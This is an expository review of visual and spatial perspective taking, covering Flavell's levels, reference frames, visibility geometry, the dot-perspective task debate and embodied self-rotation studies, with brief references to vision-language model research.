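# Visual and spatial perspective taking in people and in artificial agents

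## What visual and spatial perspective taking are

Visual perspective taking is working out whether another person sees something, or how it looks to them. Spatial perspective taking is working out where something is relative to another person's position and the direction they face. An ordinary request can require both. Developmental psychologists have studied these abilities in children since the mid-twentieth century. More recently, researchers have given similar tasks to robots and to vision-language models, AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text.

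Suppose four jars stand in a row on a table, numbered 1 to 4 from your left. Your partner stands on the opposite side, facing you, and two screens hide jars 1 and 4 from them. You can see all four. Your partner asks for "the leftmost jar".

If you ignore your partner's perspective altogether, you hand over jar 1. This is an egocentric error, because you have answered from your own view instead of your partner's. If you notice the screens but forget that your partner is facing you, you rule out jars 1 and 4, since your partner is unlikely to ask for a jar they can't see, and you hand over jar 2, the leftmost of the remaining two from where you stand. If you remember that your partner's left is your right but overlook the screens, you hand over jar 4. To get the jar your partner wants, you have to account for both the screens and the direction your partner is facing. Your partner can see only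 jars 2 and 3, and jar 3 is further to their left.

The answer depends on what your partner knows. If they set out the jars themselves before the screens went up, they might well mean jar 4. Otherwise, each wrong choice reflects a particular oversight, so requests like this are useful for testing the abilities separately. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar request for "the jar on the left". The Director Task, in which one must follow the instructions of a partner who cannot see some of the objects, relies on the same kind of conflict.

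### Self, other and object

Surtees, Apperly and Samson (2013), in *Similarities and differences in visual and spatial perspective-taking processes*, break every case of perspective taking into three components: a self, who makes the judgement; an other, whose perspective the self judges; and an object that the perspective is on. In the scene above, these are you, your partner and a jar.

Perspective taking involves two relations among three components: you, your partner and an object such as a jar. The first relation, between you and your partner, concerns how you work out their perspective. You might imagine standing where they stand, trace a line from their eyes, or apply a rule such as "they face me, so swap left and right". The second relation, between your partner and the jar, distinguishes visual from spatial perspective taking. The judgement is visual if it concerns whether your partner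 sees the jar or how it looks to them, and spatial if it concerns where the jar lies from their position.

Visual and spatial judgements both start from where the other person is and which way they face. In daily life the answers often agree, because people usually see what is in front of them. But a person can easily fail to see something in front of them because their eyes are closed, their head is turned or something blocks their view. Jar 4, for example, is in front of your partner and to their left, but they cannot see it.

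A blindfolded partner sees none of the jars, yet jar 4 is still on their left. Surtees and colleagues point out that one can make the same left-right judgement about a chair, which cannot see anything. A chair has a front because of the way people sit in it, and its front and upright position together give it a left and a right. A plain ball has no front, so it has no left or right of its own. Spatial perspective taking therefore requires only an other with a position and a direction it faces, while visual perspective taking requires one that can see. The answer to a visual question depends on where the other's eyes point and on what stands between them and the object.

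This difference matters for theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as knowledge, beliefs and intentions to others. Many psychologists regard visual perspective taking as its starting point, because judging that someone sees a jar means judging something about their mind. Spatial perspective taking does not require such a judgment, since a jar can be on someone's left without their knowing it is there.

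Researchers disagree about how much of a mind the judgement has to involve. In *Three Key Questions to Move Towards a Theoretical Framework* (2024), Samuel, Erle and eight colleagues with differing views looked for a definition they could all accept. Their definition covers any process by which someone infers something about how a scene looks or is laid out in relation to another person "or position". They also considered a definition in which a person represents a scene from someone else's viewpoint by adopting that person's perspective, but set it aside because it assumes answers to open questions, such as whether the other has to be a person.

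Samuel and colleagues consider someone who, when asked what a woman sees, names whatever lies in front of her, just as he could name what lies in front of a chair. He may well be right, but whether he has taken her perspective depends on how the term is defined. One can reserve it for cases in which he considers her mental state, or apply it to any process that solves the problem. Samuel and colleagues leave the choice open and doubt that evidence could settle it. The broader usage is more convenient for comparing children, adults and machines, because one can test whether each of them answers correctly without first deciding what, if anything, they understand about minds. However, a correct answer is little evidence of how anyone arrived at it.

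### Level 1 and Level 2

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist John Flavell and his colleagues divided visual perspective taking into two levels. Level 1 is judging whether another person sees an object. A child who has reached Level 1 understands that someone else might not see an object that the child can see. Level 2 is judging how an object looks to another person. It applies when both people see the same object, which "may nonetheless give rise to different visual impressions or experiences in the two" (Flavell, quoted in Surtees et al.).

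The standard example of Level 2 is a numeral lying flat on a table between two people, which one reads as a 6 and the other as a 9. If jar 3 had a 6 painted on its lid, your partner would see a 9. Level 2 differences can also arise from things other than position. Samuel and colleagues mention a yellow object that appears green to someone looking through a blue filter, and Surtees and colleagues mention two people who share a viewpoint, one of whom has poor eyesight and sees a blur. You can't infer the blur from geometry alone, because it depends on the person's eyes.

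Flavell's levels were about seeing, but later researchers extended them to spatial judgements. Judging whether something is in front of or behind a person counts as Level 1, and judging whether it is on their left or right counts as Level 2. Surtees and colleagues, who needed comparable labels for an experiment that crossed visual with spatial judgements, call this "somewhat arbitrary". Their main reason for it was that children use "in front" and "behind" consistently by the age of three or four, and "left" and "right" only much later. The meanings of the words don't justify the division, because a ball can be in front of one person and behind another, just as it can be on one person's left and another's right. The extension is convenient, but it doesn't by itself show whether the mind treats the visual and spatial versions of a level alike.

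In these terms, answering the request for the leftmost jar requires a Level 1 visual judgement (which jars my partner can see) and a Level 2 spatial judgement (which of those jars is furthest to my partner's left).

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Loy and Demberg (2023), in *Individual Differences in Spatial Orientation Modulate Perspective Taking in Listeners*, note that some researchers treat visual and spatial perspective taking as a single visuospatial ability with two levels. Others, including Pascale Michelon and Jeffrey Zacks in an influential 2006 paper, classify left-right judgements as visual perspective taking, although these judgements don't require anyone to see anything. So one study of "Level 2 visual perspective taking" may test judgements about how a numeral looks, while another tests judgements about which side of a doll an object is on.

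The wording of a request alone does not show which level of perspective taking it requires. A partner may ask for "the potato at the front" when two potatoes lie on the table, both within the partner's field of vision. Loy and Demberg treat this as a Level 2 judgement because the listener has to work out whose front the partner means. The word "front" can also distinguish what is before a person from what is behind them, but here both potatoes are before the partner.

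### Reference frames

"Left" has no definite meaning without a reference frame, the origin and axes used to specify a location. The linguist Stephen Levinson distinguished three kinds of reference frame in the world's languages. His *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question* (1996) illustrates them with a bottle near a chair. He calls the object being located (the bottle) the figure, and the object used to locate it (the chair) the ground.

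An intrinsic frame of reference uses the sides of the ground object, so "the bottle is in front of the chair" means that the bottle is at the chair's own front. A relative frame adds a viewpoint, as in "from where the observer stands, the bottle is to the right of the chair." An absolute frame uses fixed bearings, as in "the bottle is north of the chair." English speakers seldom talk about furniture this way, but speakers of some languages routinely do. A speaker of the Tenejapa variety of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, might ask for the "uphill" one of two cups on a table, where "uphill" means roughly south even on level ground.

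All three descriptions of the bottle can be true at once. They come apart when something turns, as the table shows.

| Frame | Description | Observer walks round the scene | Chair alone turns | Chair and bottle turn together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | in front of the chair | still true | may become false | still true |
| Relative | to the right of the chair | may become false | still true | may become false |
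| Absolute | north of the chair | still true | still true | may become false |

Levinson classifies frames of reference by how a description is put together, regardless of whose body supplies the axes. The viewpoint in a relative frame is usually the speaker's, but it can be the listener's ("to the right of the lamp, from your point of view") or a third person's. "The ball is in front of me" is intrinsic because the speaker's own body serves as the ground. Surtees and colleagues draw the distinction less carefully, roughly equating the relative frame with one's own view and the intrinsic frame with someone else's.

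A row of jars has no left end of its own, so "the leftmost jar" is a relative description that depends on a viewer, in this case your partner. If your partner had asked for "the jar on my left", the description would have been intrinsic, with your partner as the ground. In both cases you have to work out which side is your partner's left.

For perspective taking, it is more useful to sort frames by what they are attached to. An egocentric frame is centred on the observer's own body or camera. An other-centred frame is centred on another person, agent or object that has a front. Loy and Demberg use "othercentric" for interpretations from the partner's side. An allocentric frame is attached to the environment and does not depend on any viewer. If you are facing north, jar 3 is third from the left in your egocentric frame, second from the left in your partner's frame, and second from the east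 end of the row in an allocentric frame.

### The two uses of "allocentric"

Many authors use "allocentric" in a wider sense than this, and the resulting confusion predates the AI literature. The prefix comes from the Greek for "other", and the word has often meant little more than "not egocentric". Levinson noted in 1996 that it referred to coordinate systems centred outside the observer's body, with the location "often unspecified". When he matched his own three frames to the terms used elsewhere, he put both the intrinsic frame, which can be based on a chair's front, and the absolute frame, which can be based on compass bearings, under "allocentric".

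Some recent AI papers use "allocentric" to describe a map that doesn't depend on any viewer's position or orientation. *Dense Reward for Multi-View 3D Reasoning with Global Maps and Local Views* (2026) describes an allocentric map as a world-centred coordinate system that stays the same as the camera moves. *Theory of Space* (2026) has a model report an "allocentric map" in coordinates that take the model's starting position as the origin and a fixed direction as north. Although the model once stood at the origin, the map is independent of the viewer because the origin and north stay fixed when the model moves or turns.

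Other authors use "allocentric" to mean the frame of a particular person or object. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AlloEgo-VLM*, define the allocentric perspective as one that describes locations relative to surrounding objects and independently of the observer, a definition that would also fit a map. Their example, however, is other-centred. A sofa faces the camera, and a plant to its left in the image is on the sofa's own right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Allocentric Perceiver*, use the word in both senses within a few lines. They describe the allocentric system as a world-centred "cognitive map" that does not depend on where the observer is, then illustrate it with a bartender who asks a waiter to take "the beer on my right". That phrase would pick out a different beer if the bartender turned round, even though a map of the bottles on the bar would be unchanged.

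Converting to another's frame and building a viewer-free map are different operations. Wang and colleagues write the conversion as

P′ = Rᵀ(P − O)

where P is the position of a thing, O is the position of the person or object whose frame one wants, and R is a matrix whose columns are that person's right, down and forward directions. Subtracting O moves the origin to the person. Multiplying by the transpose of R then gives the distance of the thing along each of the person's own axes.

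The jars lie on a flat table, so two dimensions are enough. The first coordinate increases to your right and the second increases away from you. The jars are at (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) and (4, 1). Your partner is at (2.5, 2), facing you, so their right is the direction (−1, 0) and their forward direction is (0, −1). For jar 3, P − O is (0.5, −1), which is −0.5 along your partner's right and 1 along their forward direction, so the jar is half a unit to their left and one unit ahead. Jar 4 is one and a half units to their left, so by this calculation it is the leftmost. The arithmetic is correct, but jar 4 is the wrong answer because the formula doesn't account for the screens. A separate visibility test is needed to rule out jar 4 and leave jar 3.

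A viewer-free map might record that the jars run from west to east in numerical order, which remains true wherever you or your partner go. But you can't work out from the map alone which jar is leftmost for your partner. You also need to know where they stand and which way they face. Levinson makes the general point with his bottle example. If you know only that the bottle is north of the chair, you can't work out whether it is to the left or right of the chair for a given observer. If you also know that the chair faces north, you can at least conclude that the bottle is at the chair's front.

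It is also possible to convert between viewpoints without a map of the room. In the jar scene, the rule "they face me, so swap left and right" is enough to pick out your partner's left. But the rule works only while the two of you face each other. If your partner walks to the end of the table and looks along the row, they see the jars one behind another, and none is leftmost. The swap now gives a wrong answer, although the map has not changed. A person or a model may therefore be good at keeping a map and poor at converting between viewpoints, or the reverse, and a score for "allocentric reasoning" could reflect either ability, depending on the questions in the test.

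## Working out whether another can see something

For another person to see a thing, two conditions have to hold. It must fall within their field of view, and nothing opaque may cut the straight line from their eyes to it. Write E for the position of their eyes, g for the direction of their gaze (a vector of length 1), α for the angle that their field of view extends to either side of that direction, T for the position of the target, and B for the space that other opaque things fill. The person can see the target if

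g · (T − E) ≥ |T − E| cos α

and

E + t(T − E) lies outside B for every t between 0 and 1.

The first condition holds when the angle between the gaze and the target is at most α. The second holds when no point on the line from the eyes (t = 0) to the target (t = 1) is inside anything opaque.

In the jar scene, your partner's eyes are at (2.5, 2) and their gaze runs along (0, −1), towards you. Let their field of view extend 90° to either side, so that cos α = 0. Suppose the screen in front of jar 4 runs from (3.5, 1.2) to (4.5, 1.2). Jar 4 is at (4, 1), so T − E is (1.5, −1) and g · (T − E) is 1, which is more than 0, so the jar is within the field of view. But the line from your partner's eyes to the jar reaches the screen's row at t = 0.8, where its first coordinate is 2.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 3.7. The screen covers that point, so your partner can't see jar 4. The line to jar 3 crosses the same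 row at 2.9 and misses the screen, so your partner can see jar 3. A real jar is larger than a point, so a fuller test checks several points on its surface, as some robots do.

People can often just check whether the object is in front of the other person's body. This shortcut fails when a barrier or closed eyelids violate the second condition, or when a turned head violates the first. For example, if your partner looks to their right, g becomes (−1, 0) and g · (T − E) for jar 3 falls to −0.5. They no longer see the jar, even though it is still in front of their chest.

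### Tracing a line of sight

Neither condition depends on your own position, so if people make the judgement in roughly this way, it shouldn't matter much how far round the table the other person is. Pascale Michelon and Jeffrey Zacks tested this in their 2006 paper. They photographed a doll at the edge of a square table that held several objects and some small upright barriers, and asked students whether the doll could see a particular object. On half the trials a barrier hid it from the doll. All the objects were in front of the doll, so students couldn't answer correctly just by checking whether the object was in front of it. They made errors on only 4 to 8% of trials across the four experiments, so people do take barriers into account when asked what another can see.

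Michelon and Zacks varied the angular disparity, the angle between the direction the observer faces and the direction the other faces. In their first experiment, with 24 students, response times did not rise with the disparity, but 11 of the students said they had tried to memorise which objects the doll could see from each place. The second experiment, with another 24 students, made memorising harder by changing the number of barriers from trial to trial. It also compared objects 8 or 17 inches from the doll with objects 26 or 27.5 inches away. Students took 64 milliseconds longer to respond when the objects were far from the doll. Their response times rose slightly between 0° and 90° and then levelled off. A third experiment replaced the doll with a yellow asterisk and asked what an observer would see from there. Responses took 66 milliseconds longer for far objects, and angular disparity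 made no reliable difference.

Michelon and Zacks concluded that people trace a line from the other viewer to the object, much as they scan along a path in a mental image, and that longer lines take longer to trace. Slower responses to far objects do not establish this on their own, because they also occurred when students judged whether an object was on the doll's left or right. Those left-right judgements slowed steadily as the angle between the student's and the doll's viewpoints increased. In the second and third experiments, the near objects were also further off to the doll's side, which may have made them easier to sort into left and right. The fourth experiment separated distance from this sideways angle. Distance then had a larger effect on visibility judgements, which took about 47 milliseconds longer for far objects, than on left-right judgements. Visibility judgements took an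 average of 1,021 milliseconds when the viewpoints differed by 0°, 1,099 at 90° and 1,036 at 180°. The difference in viewpoint therefore had some effect, but times did not rise steadily, as one would expect if students had imagined themselves turning to face the same way as the doll.

The line-tracing account fits these results well. However, each experiment compared only a near group of objects with a far group, so the results show that longer lines take longer, but not that the time grows in proportion to the length. Students also seem to have handled the asterisk, which has no eyes or mind, in the same way as the doll, so people can apparently trace a line of sight from a bare spot on a table.

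### Two systems for reading minds

These students were asked what someone could see. It is harder to tell whether people work this out when nobody has asked them to, and psychologists have argued about it for more than a decade.

In 2009, Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that people have two separate systems for theory of mind. *Direct and indirect measures of Level-2 perspective-taking in children and adults* (Surtees, Butterfill and Apperly, 2011) summarises the account. One system is flexible but slow and effortful, while the other is fast and undemanding but can handle only simple cases. The proposal is meant to explain why infants and chimpanzees, with limited mental resources, take account of what others can see, while adults under time pressure still make egocentric errors.

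Apperly and Butterfill expected the fast system to have characteristic limits, as the quick perception of number does. People can see at a glance how many objects there are if there are only three or four, but have to count larger sets. For perspective taking, the limit might lie between Level 1 and Level 2. The fast system could register that someone sees a numeral without being able to represent that it looks like a 9 to them. If so, adults should make Level 1 judgements automatically, but not Level 2 judgements.

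### The dot-perspective task

The main evidence for automatic Level 1 judgements comes from a task that Samson, Apperly and colleagues (2010), in *Seeing it their way*, introduced. Each trial went as follows:

1. A cross appeared on the screen for 750 milliseconds.
2. After a gap of half a second, the word "you", "he" or "she" appeared for 750 milliseconds, to indicate whose view the participant should judge.
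3. After another half-second gap, a digit from 0 to 3 appeared for 750 milliseconds.
4. A picture of a room appeared. A human figure, the avatar, stood in the middle facing the left or right wall, and there were usually red dots on one or two of the walls.
5. The participant had two seconds to press a button for "yes" if the digit matched the number of dots visible from the given view, or for "no" if it did not.

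Suppose the avatar faces left, with two dots on the left wall and one on the right. You see three dots and she sees two, so the views are inconsistent. If all three dots are on the left wall, you both see three and the views are consistent. The most important trials begin with "you", because the avatar is irrelevant on them and a participant who ignored her would be equally quick whether or not the views were consistent. Samson and colleagues analysed only the trials on which "yes" was correct, because on "no" trials the digits were easier to reject when the views agreed.

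The table gives the extra time that participants took when the views differed. Each experiment had 16 participants.

| Experiment | Judging own view | Judging avatar's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1: both kinds of trial mixed | 48 ms | 107 ms |
| 2: each kind in its own block | 37 ms | 97 ms |
| 3: own view only, avatar in the room | 21 ms | not tested |
| 3: own view only, rectangle in the room | no reliable difference | not tested |

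The right-hand column shows the familiar interference from one's own view. The surprising result is in the left-hand column, where participants were slower to report what they themselves saw when the avatar saw something different. This happened even in the third experiment, where they never had to judge the avatar's view. Samson and colleagues called this altercentric intrusion, and concluded that people compute what others see quickly and involuntarily. Since the name presupposes that explanation, "the consistency effect" is a more neutral term for the slowing on "you" trials.

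The first experiment also found that when the two views agreed, participants judged the avatar's view faster than their own (605 versus 643 milliseconds). This advantage does not seem to be general. *New Insights into the Inter-Individual Variability in Perspective Taking* (Bukowski and Samson, 2017) pooled data from 346 people in six experiments that used the task and found that they were better on average at judging their own view, although about a fifth showed the reverse.

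Surtees and colleagues then built a Level 2 version to test the other half of the two-system account. An avatar stood across a table from the participant, with a numeral either on the wall or flat on the table. A 6 on the table looked like a 9 to the avatar, but a 0 or an 8 looked the same to both. The participants, 80 children aged 6 to 11 and 20 adults, were slower to judge what the avatar saw when their own view differed, but the avatar's differing view had no detectable effect when they judged what they saw themselves. In *Unintentional perspective-taking calculates whether something is seen*, Surtees, Samson and Apperly (2016) likewise concluded that people unintentionally compute whether someone else sees a thing, but not how it looks to them.

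The two-system account predicts this pattern. But we would also expect it if the avatar in the original task merely drew participants' attention to one side of the room. The numeral version has only one numeral, and drawing attention to it would not make a 6 look like a 9.

### Perspective or attention

Cecilia Heyes developed this alternative in 2014 and called it "submentalizing". She argued that general processes such as attention can produce behaviour that looks like mind reading without anyone representing a mind. On this account, the direction the avatar faces guides the participant's attention to all the dots when they are all on the wall in front of her. If some are behind her, it guides attention away from those dots, and counting takes longer. Samson and colleagues' rectangle would not have had this effect because it did not clearly point either way.

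In the same year Idalmis Santiesteban, Heyes and colleagues replaced the avatar with an arrow and found a similar consistency effect. This may be because people associate arrows with someone looking along them, but that explanation is less convincing for a desk fan, which also produced the effect in Vestner, Balsys and colleagues' *The self-consistency effect seen on the Dot Perspective Task* (2022). These results show that direction is enough to produce a consistency effect, but not whether a human figure adds something more.

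The original task can't separate the two explanations because nothing stands between the avatar and the wall, so the dots in front of her are exactly the dots she can see. To separate the explanations, an experiment has to stop the avatar from seeing the dots while she keeps facing the same way, so that the second condition of the visibility formula fails and the first still holds.

Some researchers have used barriers to test whether the consistency effect depends on what the avatar or person can see. Gardner and Thorn (2024) review the conflicting results in *Submentalizing*. Baker and colleagues (2016) found the effect only when the avatar could see the dots. Langton (2018), in *I Don't See It Your Way*, found that it persisted even when barriers blocked the view. He used photographs of people in one experiment and a live person in the other, so the artificial look of the usual avatar can't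 explain his result.

Samson and colleagues had suggested that the consistency effect might vanish if participants believed the avatar couldn't see. Furlanetto and colleagues tested this in 2016 by letting participants try on transparent and opaque goggles, then showing them an avatar wearing one kind or the other. The effect appeared only with the transparent goggles, even though the avatar faced the same way in both cases. This looked like strong evidence for perspective taking, but Holland, Shin and Phillips (2021), in *Do you see what I see?*, list three later studies with goggles or blindfolds that partly or wholly failed to replicate the result. Westra and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond avatars and arrows*, call the results of such tests "somewhat equivocal".

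### Two avatars at once

In *Seeing it both ways*, Michael, Wolf and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the explanations by adding a second avatar. Every test trial had dots on both walls and either no avatar, one avatar, or two facing opposite ways. Participants counted only the dots they saw themselves. If avatars direct attention, two of them should help by directing it to both walls. They should not help if participants compute what each avatar sees, because the two counts would conflict.

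Michael and colleagues scored performance by dividing response time by the proportion of correct answers, so lower scores are better.

| Experiment | No avatar | One avatar | Two avatars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: avatars appear 800 ms before the dots | 678 | 681 | 662 |
| 2: avatars and dots appear together | 581 | 593 | 608 |
| 3: as in 1, with a second task on tones | 714 | 717 | 774 |

Two avatars helped in the first experiment, as the attention account predicts. They hurt in the second, which used the original dot task's timing, and in the third, where the extra task was meant to disrupt how people direct their attention. Michael and colleagues concluded that the original task measures perspective taking, and that attention takes over only when the avatar appears well before the dots.

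The evidence for Michael and colleagues' interpretation of this striking reversal is weaker than it looks. The experiments had only 18 to 20 participants each. In the second, participants did reliably worse with two avatars than with none, but not reliably worse than with one. By the researchers' own reasoning, a single avatar with a conflicting view should also impair performance, yet participants never did reliably worse with one avatar than with none. A second avatar also gives people more to look at, which might slow them down regardless of what it can see.

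### Changing the order of events

Gardner and Thorn tried to remove the influence of attention by swapping the last two steps of the trial, so that participants saw the room before the digit. Participants then answered while looking at a digit in the centre of the screen, with no avatar in sight. Among 79 people, the consistency effect was 83 milliseconds in the original order and disappeared in the new one.

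The effect on errors, by contrast, was similar in both orders. Participants made about 5 percentage points more errors when the views differed than when they matched in the original order, and about 4 points more in the new one. Pesimena and Soranzo had suggested in 2023 that an effect on errors like this reflects perspective taking, separate from shifts of attention. In their experiment with pictures of dragons, when a dragon had an arrow-like tail that pointed the opposite way from its head, the effect on response times vanished but the effect on errors persisted. But Gardner and Thorn found the error effect with arrows too, at 7 points against 5 for avatars. They also found that it depended on participants having to switch between their own view and the other. They attributed it to the difficulty of keeping track of which question is current. Someone who has just been asked what "she"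 sees may answer for her again when the cue says "you".

This explains the errors well, but the response times are less conclusive. In the new order, the digit appeared 1.25 seconds after the room. That may be long enough to resolve a conflict between two perspectives, as well as to recover from a shift of attention, so the missing delay could be consistent with both accounts.

### The pooled evidence

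The individual experiments are small and their results conflict, so the pooled data deserve more weight than any one of them. Holland and colleagues combined 23 experiments with 1,381 people and coded every condition for whether the figure pointed towards all the dots and whether an agent in the scene could see them all. Direction had the larger effect on response times, but the effect of what the agent could see remained when they controlled for direction (p = 0.044).

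That remainder is the best pooled evidence for unprompted perspective taking, but it is fragile. Holland and colleagues presented the analysis as preliminary. They had data from 11 of the 50 publications they identified, including Furlanetto's goggles study but none of the three that had trouble replicating it. *Connecting the Dots*, a larger reanalysis of 39 publications and 4,063 people, concludes that attention can largely explain the consistency effect. Perspective taking may still contribute, but the case for it is weaker than it seemed in 2010.

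Even if people sometimes compute another's view unasked, they may not do so automatically. Holland and colleagues call a process automatic if a stimulus triggers it by reflex and the person can't suppress it. They call it spontaneous if it is fast and unconscious but depends on what the person is attending to or trying to do. In their data, the agent's view had a larger effect when the task also required participants to judge that view. In *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task*, Rubio-Fernandez, Long and colleagues concluded that the process is not automatic, based on work with adults, schoolchildren and children who had only recently gained their sight.

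Recent work on beliefs supports the same conclusion. In two preregistered studies, with 113 and 157 people, Speiger and colleagues (2025) found that another person's belief could bias where participants searched for an object. The bias appeared only in participants who had done an explicit version of the task first and had started with a case of false belief.

The dispute has practical consequences because researchers have used the dot task to study autism, schizophrenia and psychopathy. In 2014, for example, Schwarzkopf and colleagues found the usual consistency effect in autistic participants. This finding challenges the view that autistic people tend not to track what others see unless they make a deliberate effort, but only if the effect reflects perspective taking rather than attention. *Connecting the Dots* advises against using the task in its current form to assess implicit theory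 of mind.

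## Working out where things lie from another's position

On a flat surface, the earlier formula for converting a location to another person's frame comes down to two short sums. As before, the first coordinate increases to your right and the second increases away from you. Subtract the other person's position from the object's to get the offset d = (x, y). Let f = (a, b) be the direction they face, as a vector of length 1. Turning f a quarter-turn clockwise gives their right-hand direction, r = (b, −a). Then

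d · f = ax + by

is how far ahead of them the object is, and

d · r = bx − ay

is how far it is to their right. A negative value of d · f means that the object is behind them, and a negative value of d · r means that it is on their left. If they face the same way as you, f is (0, 1) and d · r is simply x, so your right is also theirs.

### Where the swapping rule fails

If the other person faces you, f is (0, −1) and r is (−1, 0), so d · r is −x. Anything further to your right than they are is on their left, and anything further to your left is on their right. Swapping left and right therefore gives the correct answer for every object on the table.

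Now suppose they face to your right, so that f is (1, 0) and r is (0, −1). A cup lies at offset (1, 1) from them and a spoon at (1, −1).

| Object | Offset d | Side of them from your view | d · f | d · r | Side from their view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | (1, 1) | right | 1 | −1 | left |
| Spoon | (1, −1) | right | 1 | 1 | right |

From where you sit, both objects are to the right of the other person, so a rule that uses only your own left and right treats them alike. Swapping left and right puts both objects on the person's left, which is wrong for the spoon, while not swapping puts both on their right, which is wrong for the cup. The spoon is nearer to you than the cup, but the rule ignores distance. A new rule, "whatever is nearer to me is on their right", would work here but give the wrong answers if the person turned to face your left.

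At other angles, each shortcut works some of the time. Two lines through the other person, one along the direction you face and one along the direction they face, cross at the angular disparity, θ. If you keep your own left and right, you misplace objects in the two wedges of angle θ, which together cover θ/180 of the directions around the person, and if you swap, you misplace all the others. With objects spread evenly around the person, keeping your own left and right is correct three-quarters of the time at 45°, swapping is correct eight times out of nine at 160°, and either shortcut is correct half the time at 90°. A test that always seats the other person directly opposite can't distinguish someone who converts between frames from someone who just swaps.

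### Imagining oneself in the other's place

Michelon and Zacks, whose visibility experiments the previous section described, also asked the same students whether objects were on the doll's left. They expected students to use imagined self-rotation, which means mentally turning one's own body into the other's position, finding the object in the imagined scene and judging which side it is on. They thought students were less likely to trace the doll's line of sight and apply a rule such as "if she is on my right, her right is above the line", because this would take a different rule for each place at the table.

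Response times fitted this expectation. In the fourth experiment, left-right judgements took an average of 756 milliseconds when the viewpoints matched, 855 when they differed by 90° and 974 when they differed by 180°. Students were also about 60 milliseconds faster when the object was 32° rather than 20° from the imagined observer's straight-ahead line, presumably because it was more clearly on the left or right.

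Response times could rise steadily because people imagine turning themselves, but also because they imagine the table turning or because the answer conflicts more with their own view. In *The embodied nature of spatial perspective taking* (2010), Kessler and Thomson looked for more direct evidence by changing how participants sat. The direction of your trunk is not part of the formula, and turning it does not change what you see as long as your head stays still. If turning it still affects how quickly you answer, you are probably using a sense of your own body. Participants answered faster with the body turned towards the other's position and slower with it turned away.

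Kessler and Rutherford (2010) applied the method to both left-right and visibility judgements in *The two forms of visuo-spatial perspective taking are differently embodied*. Participants saw photographs of a person sitting at a round table, 60°, 110° or 160° to either side of the participant's own position. Four grey hemispheres surrounded an upright block in the middle of the table, and one of them turned red. In some sets of trials, participants pressed a key to say whether the red hemisphere was on the person's left or right, and in others, whether the person could see it. Participants kept their heads on a chin rest, facing the screen, with their bodies turned 60° to one side.

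Among the 23 people in the analysis, left-right judgements slowed as the angle grew, but were faster at every angle when the participant's body was turned in the direction of the imagined rotation. Neither angle nor posture had a reliable effect on visibility judgements. *A cross-culture, cross-gender comparison of perspective taking mechanisms* (Kessler, Cao and colleagues, 2014) found the same basic pattern in 64 European and 64 Chinese participants, and in men and women. *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking* (Surtees and colleagues, 2013) had already extended the posture test to further visual and spatial judgements.

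The 2014 instructions may have encouraged this strategy, since they told participants to "try to place yourself in the other person's perspective". They can't explain the whole pattern, because participants received the same instruction for the visibility judgements. But they make the experiment better evidence of how people can make left-right judgements than of how they make them without such instructions.

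Posture also affects some people's judgements more than others'. Kessler and Wang (2012), in *Spatial perspective taking is an embodied process, but not for everyone*, reanalysed the 2010 data and found weaker posture effects in men than in women, and in people with low scores for social skills. Women slowed down more at large angles, so relying more on one's body does not seem to make the judgement quicker.

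Some people may not imagine turning at all. Gardner, Brazier and colleagues (2013), in *Strategy modulates spatial perspective-taking*, asked 92 people to make quick spatial judgements from a figure's perspective. A control task without a figure measured how well they could hold back a response on the same side as the stimulus. Performance on the two tasks was related, which Gardner and colleagues took as evidence for a "disembodied" route that depends on suppressing the obvious response. Swapping left and right could be one such route, as it requires overriding the answer from one's own perspective.

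### Why front and behind are easier

Kessler and Rutherford explain why front and behind are easier than left and right by how bodies look. A person's face and eyes mark their front, so you can see f directly. Their left and right sides look much the same, so you have to work out r from f, and if you turn f the wrong way you get left instead of right. The formula doesn't account for the difference, because both sums are equally short and both results change as the other person turns.

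To test this explanation, Kessler and Rutherford repeated their experiment with a new group of 23 people, who answered aloud. Participants said whether the red hemisphere was "left" or "right", or whether it was "in front" of or "behind" the central block, from the seated person's perspective. Angle and posture again affected "left" and "right" answers. Posture had no effect on "in front" and "behind" answers, which did not become slower overall as the angle grew.

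Participants' own seats still seemed to affect how quickly they answered. As the person moved further round the table, "behind" answers became faster and "in front" answers slower. With the person at 60°, the hemisphere in front of the block is closer to the participant, while at 160° the hemisphere behind it is closer. Participants therefore seem to have worked from their own view of the table, without first imagining themselves somewhere else.

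Kessler and Rutherford concluded that people use the line of sight to judge front and behind, just as they do to judge visibility. This similarity is less surprising because the hemisphere "behind" the block was always the one that the block hid from the seated person, so both tasks divided the hemispheres in the same way. The experiment did not test whether people find it equally easy to judge that something is behind a person's back.

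If left and right do take more effort, people might adopt a partner's frame for "in front" and keep their own for "left". Kessler and Rutherford predicted this, and it would make it harder to tell whose left a speaker means.

### Moving there or being there

Kessler and Thomson suggested that imagined self-rotation may have developed from physically moving to share another's view, as apes do when they walk round an obstacle to see what a person is looking at. If imagined self-rotation resembles a real move, an obstacle might hinder it too. Samuel, Salo and colleagues tested this with a real wall in *Teleporting into walls?* (2022).

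Participants sat at one edge of a computer screen that lay flat on a table, with another edge touching the wall. On each trial they heard "four" or "six" and saw two digits in a grid of four squares. A figure appeared at one edge of the screen, sometimes the edge by the wall, where nobody could have sat. Participants had to find the digit that was the right way up for the figure and press one of four buttons to show where it lay from the figure's position.

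The wall made no reliable difference. Among 36 people, average response times for possible and impossible positions differed by 25 milliseconds, and the data were 11 times more likely if the wall did not slow people down than if it did. Perhaps participants had imagined themselves inside the picture, where there was no wall. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with another 36 people, replacing the figure with a black circle and telling participants to answer as if they were sitting at that edge of the table. The difference was 18 milliseconds, again not reliable, but the data were only twice as likely if the wall had no effect than if it had one, short of the researchers' standard of three times.

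An earlier experiment by Cavallo and colleagues (2017) had suggested otherwise. Participants located an apple on a table in a computer-generated room, and were faster when it was on their right. This advantage carried over to the right-hand side of someone opposite, but disappeared when wardrobes blocked access to the far side. However, the blocked scene also lacked the human figure and contained two extra pieces of furniture, so the obstacle was not the only change. Overall response times did not differ reliably between the scenes.

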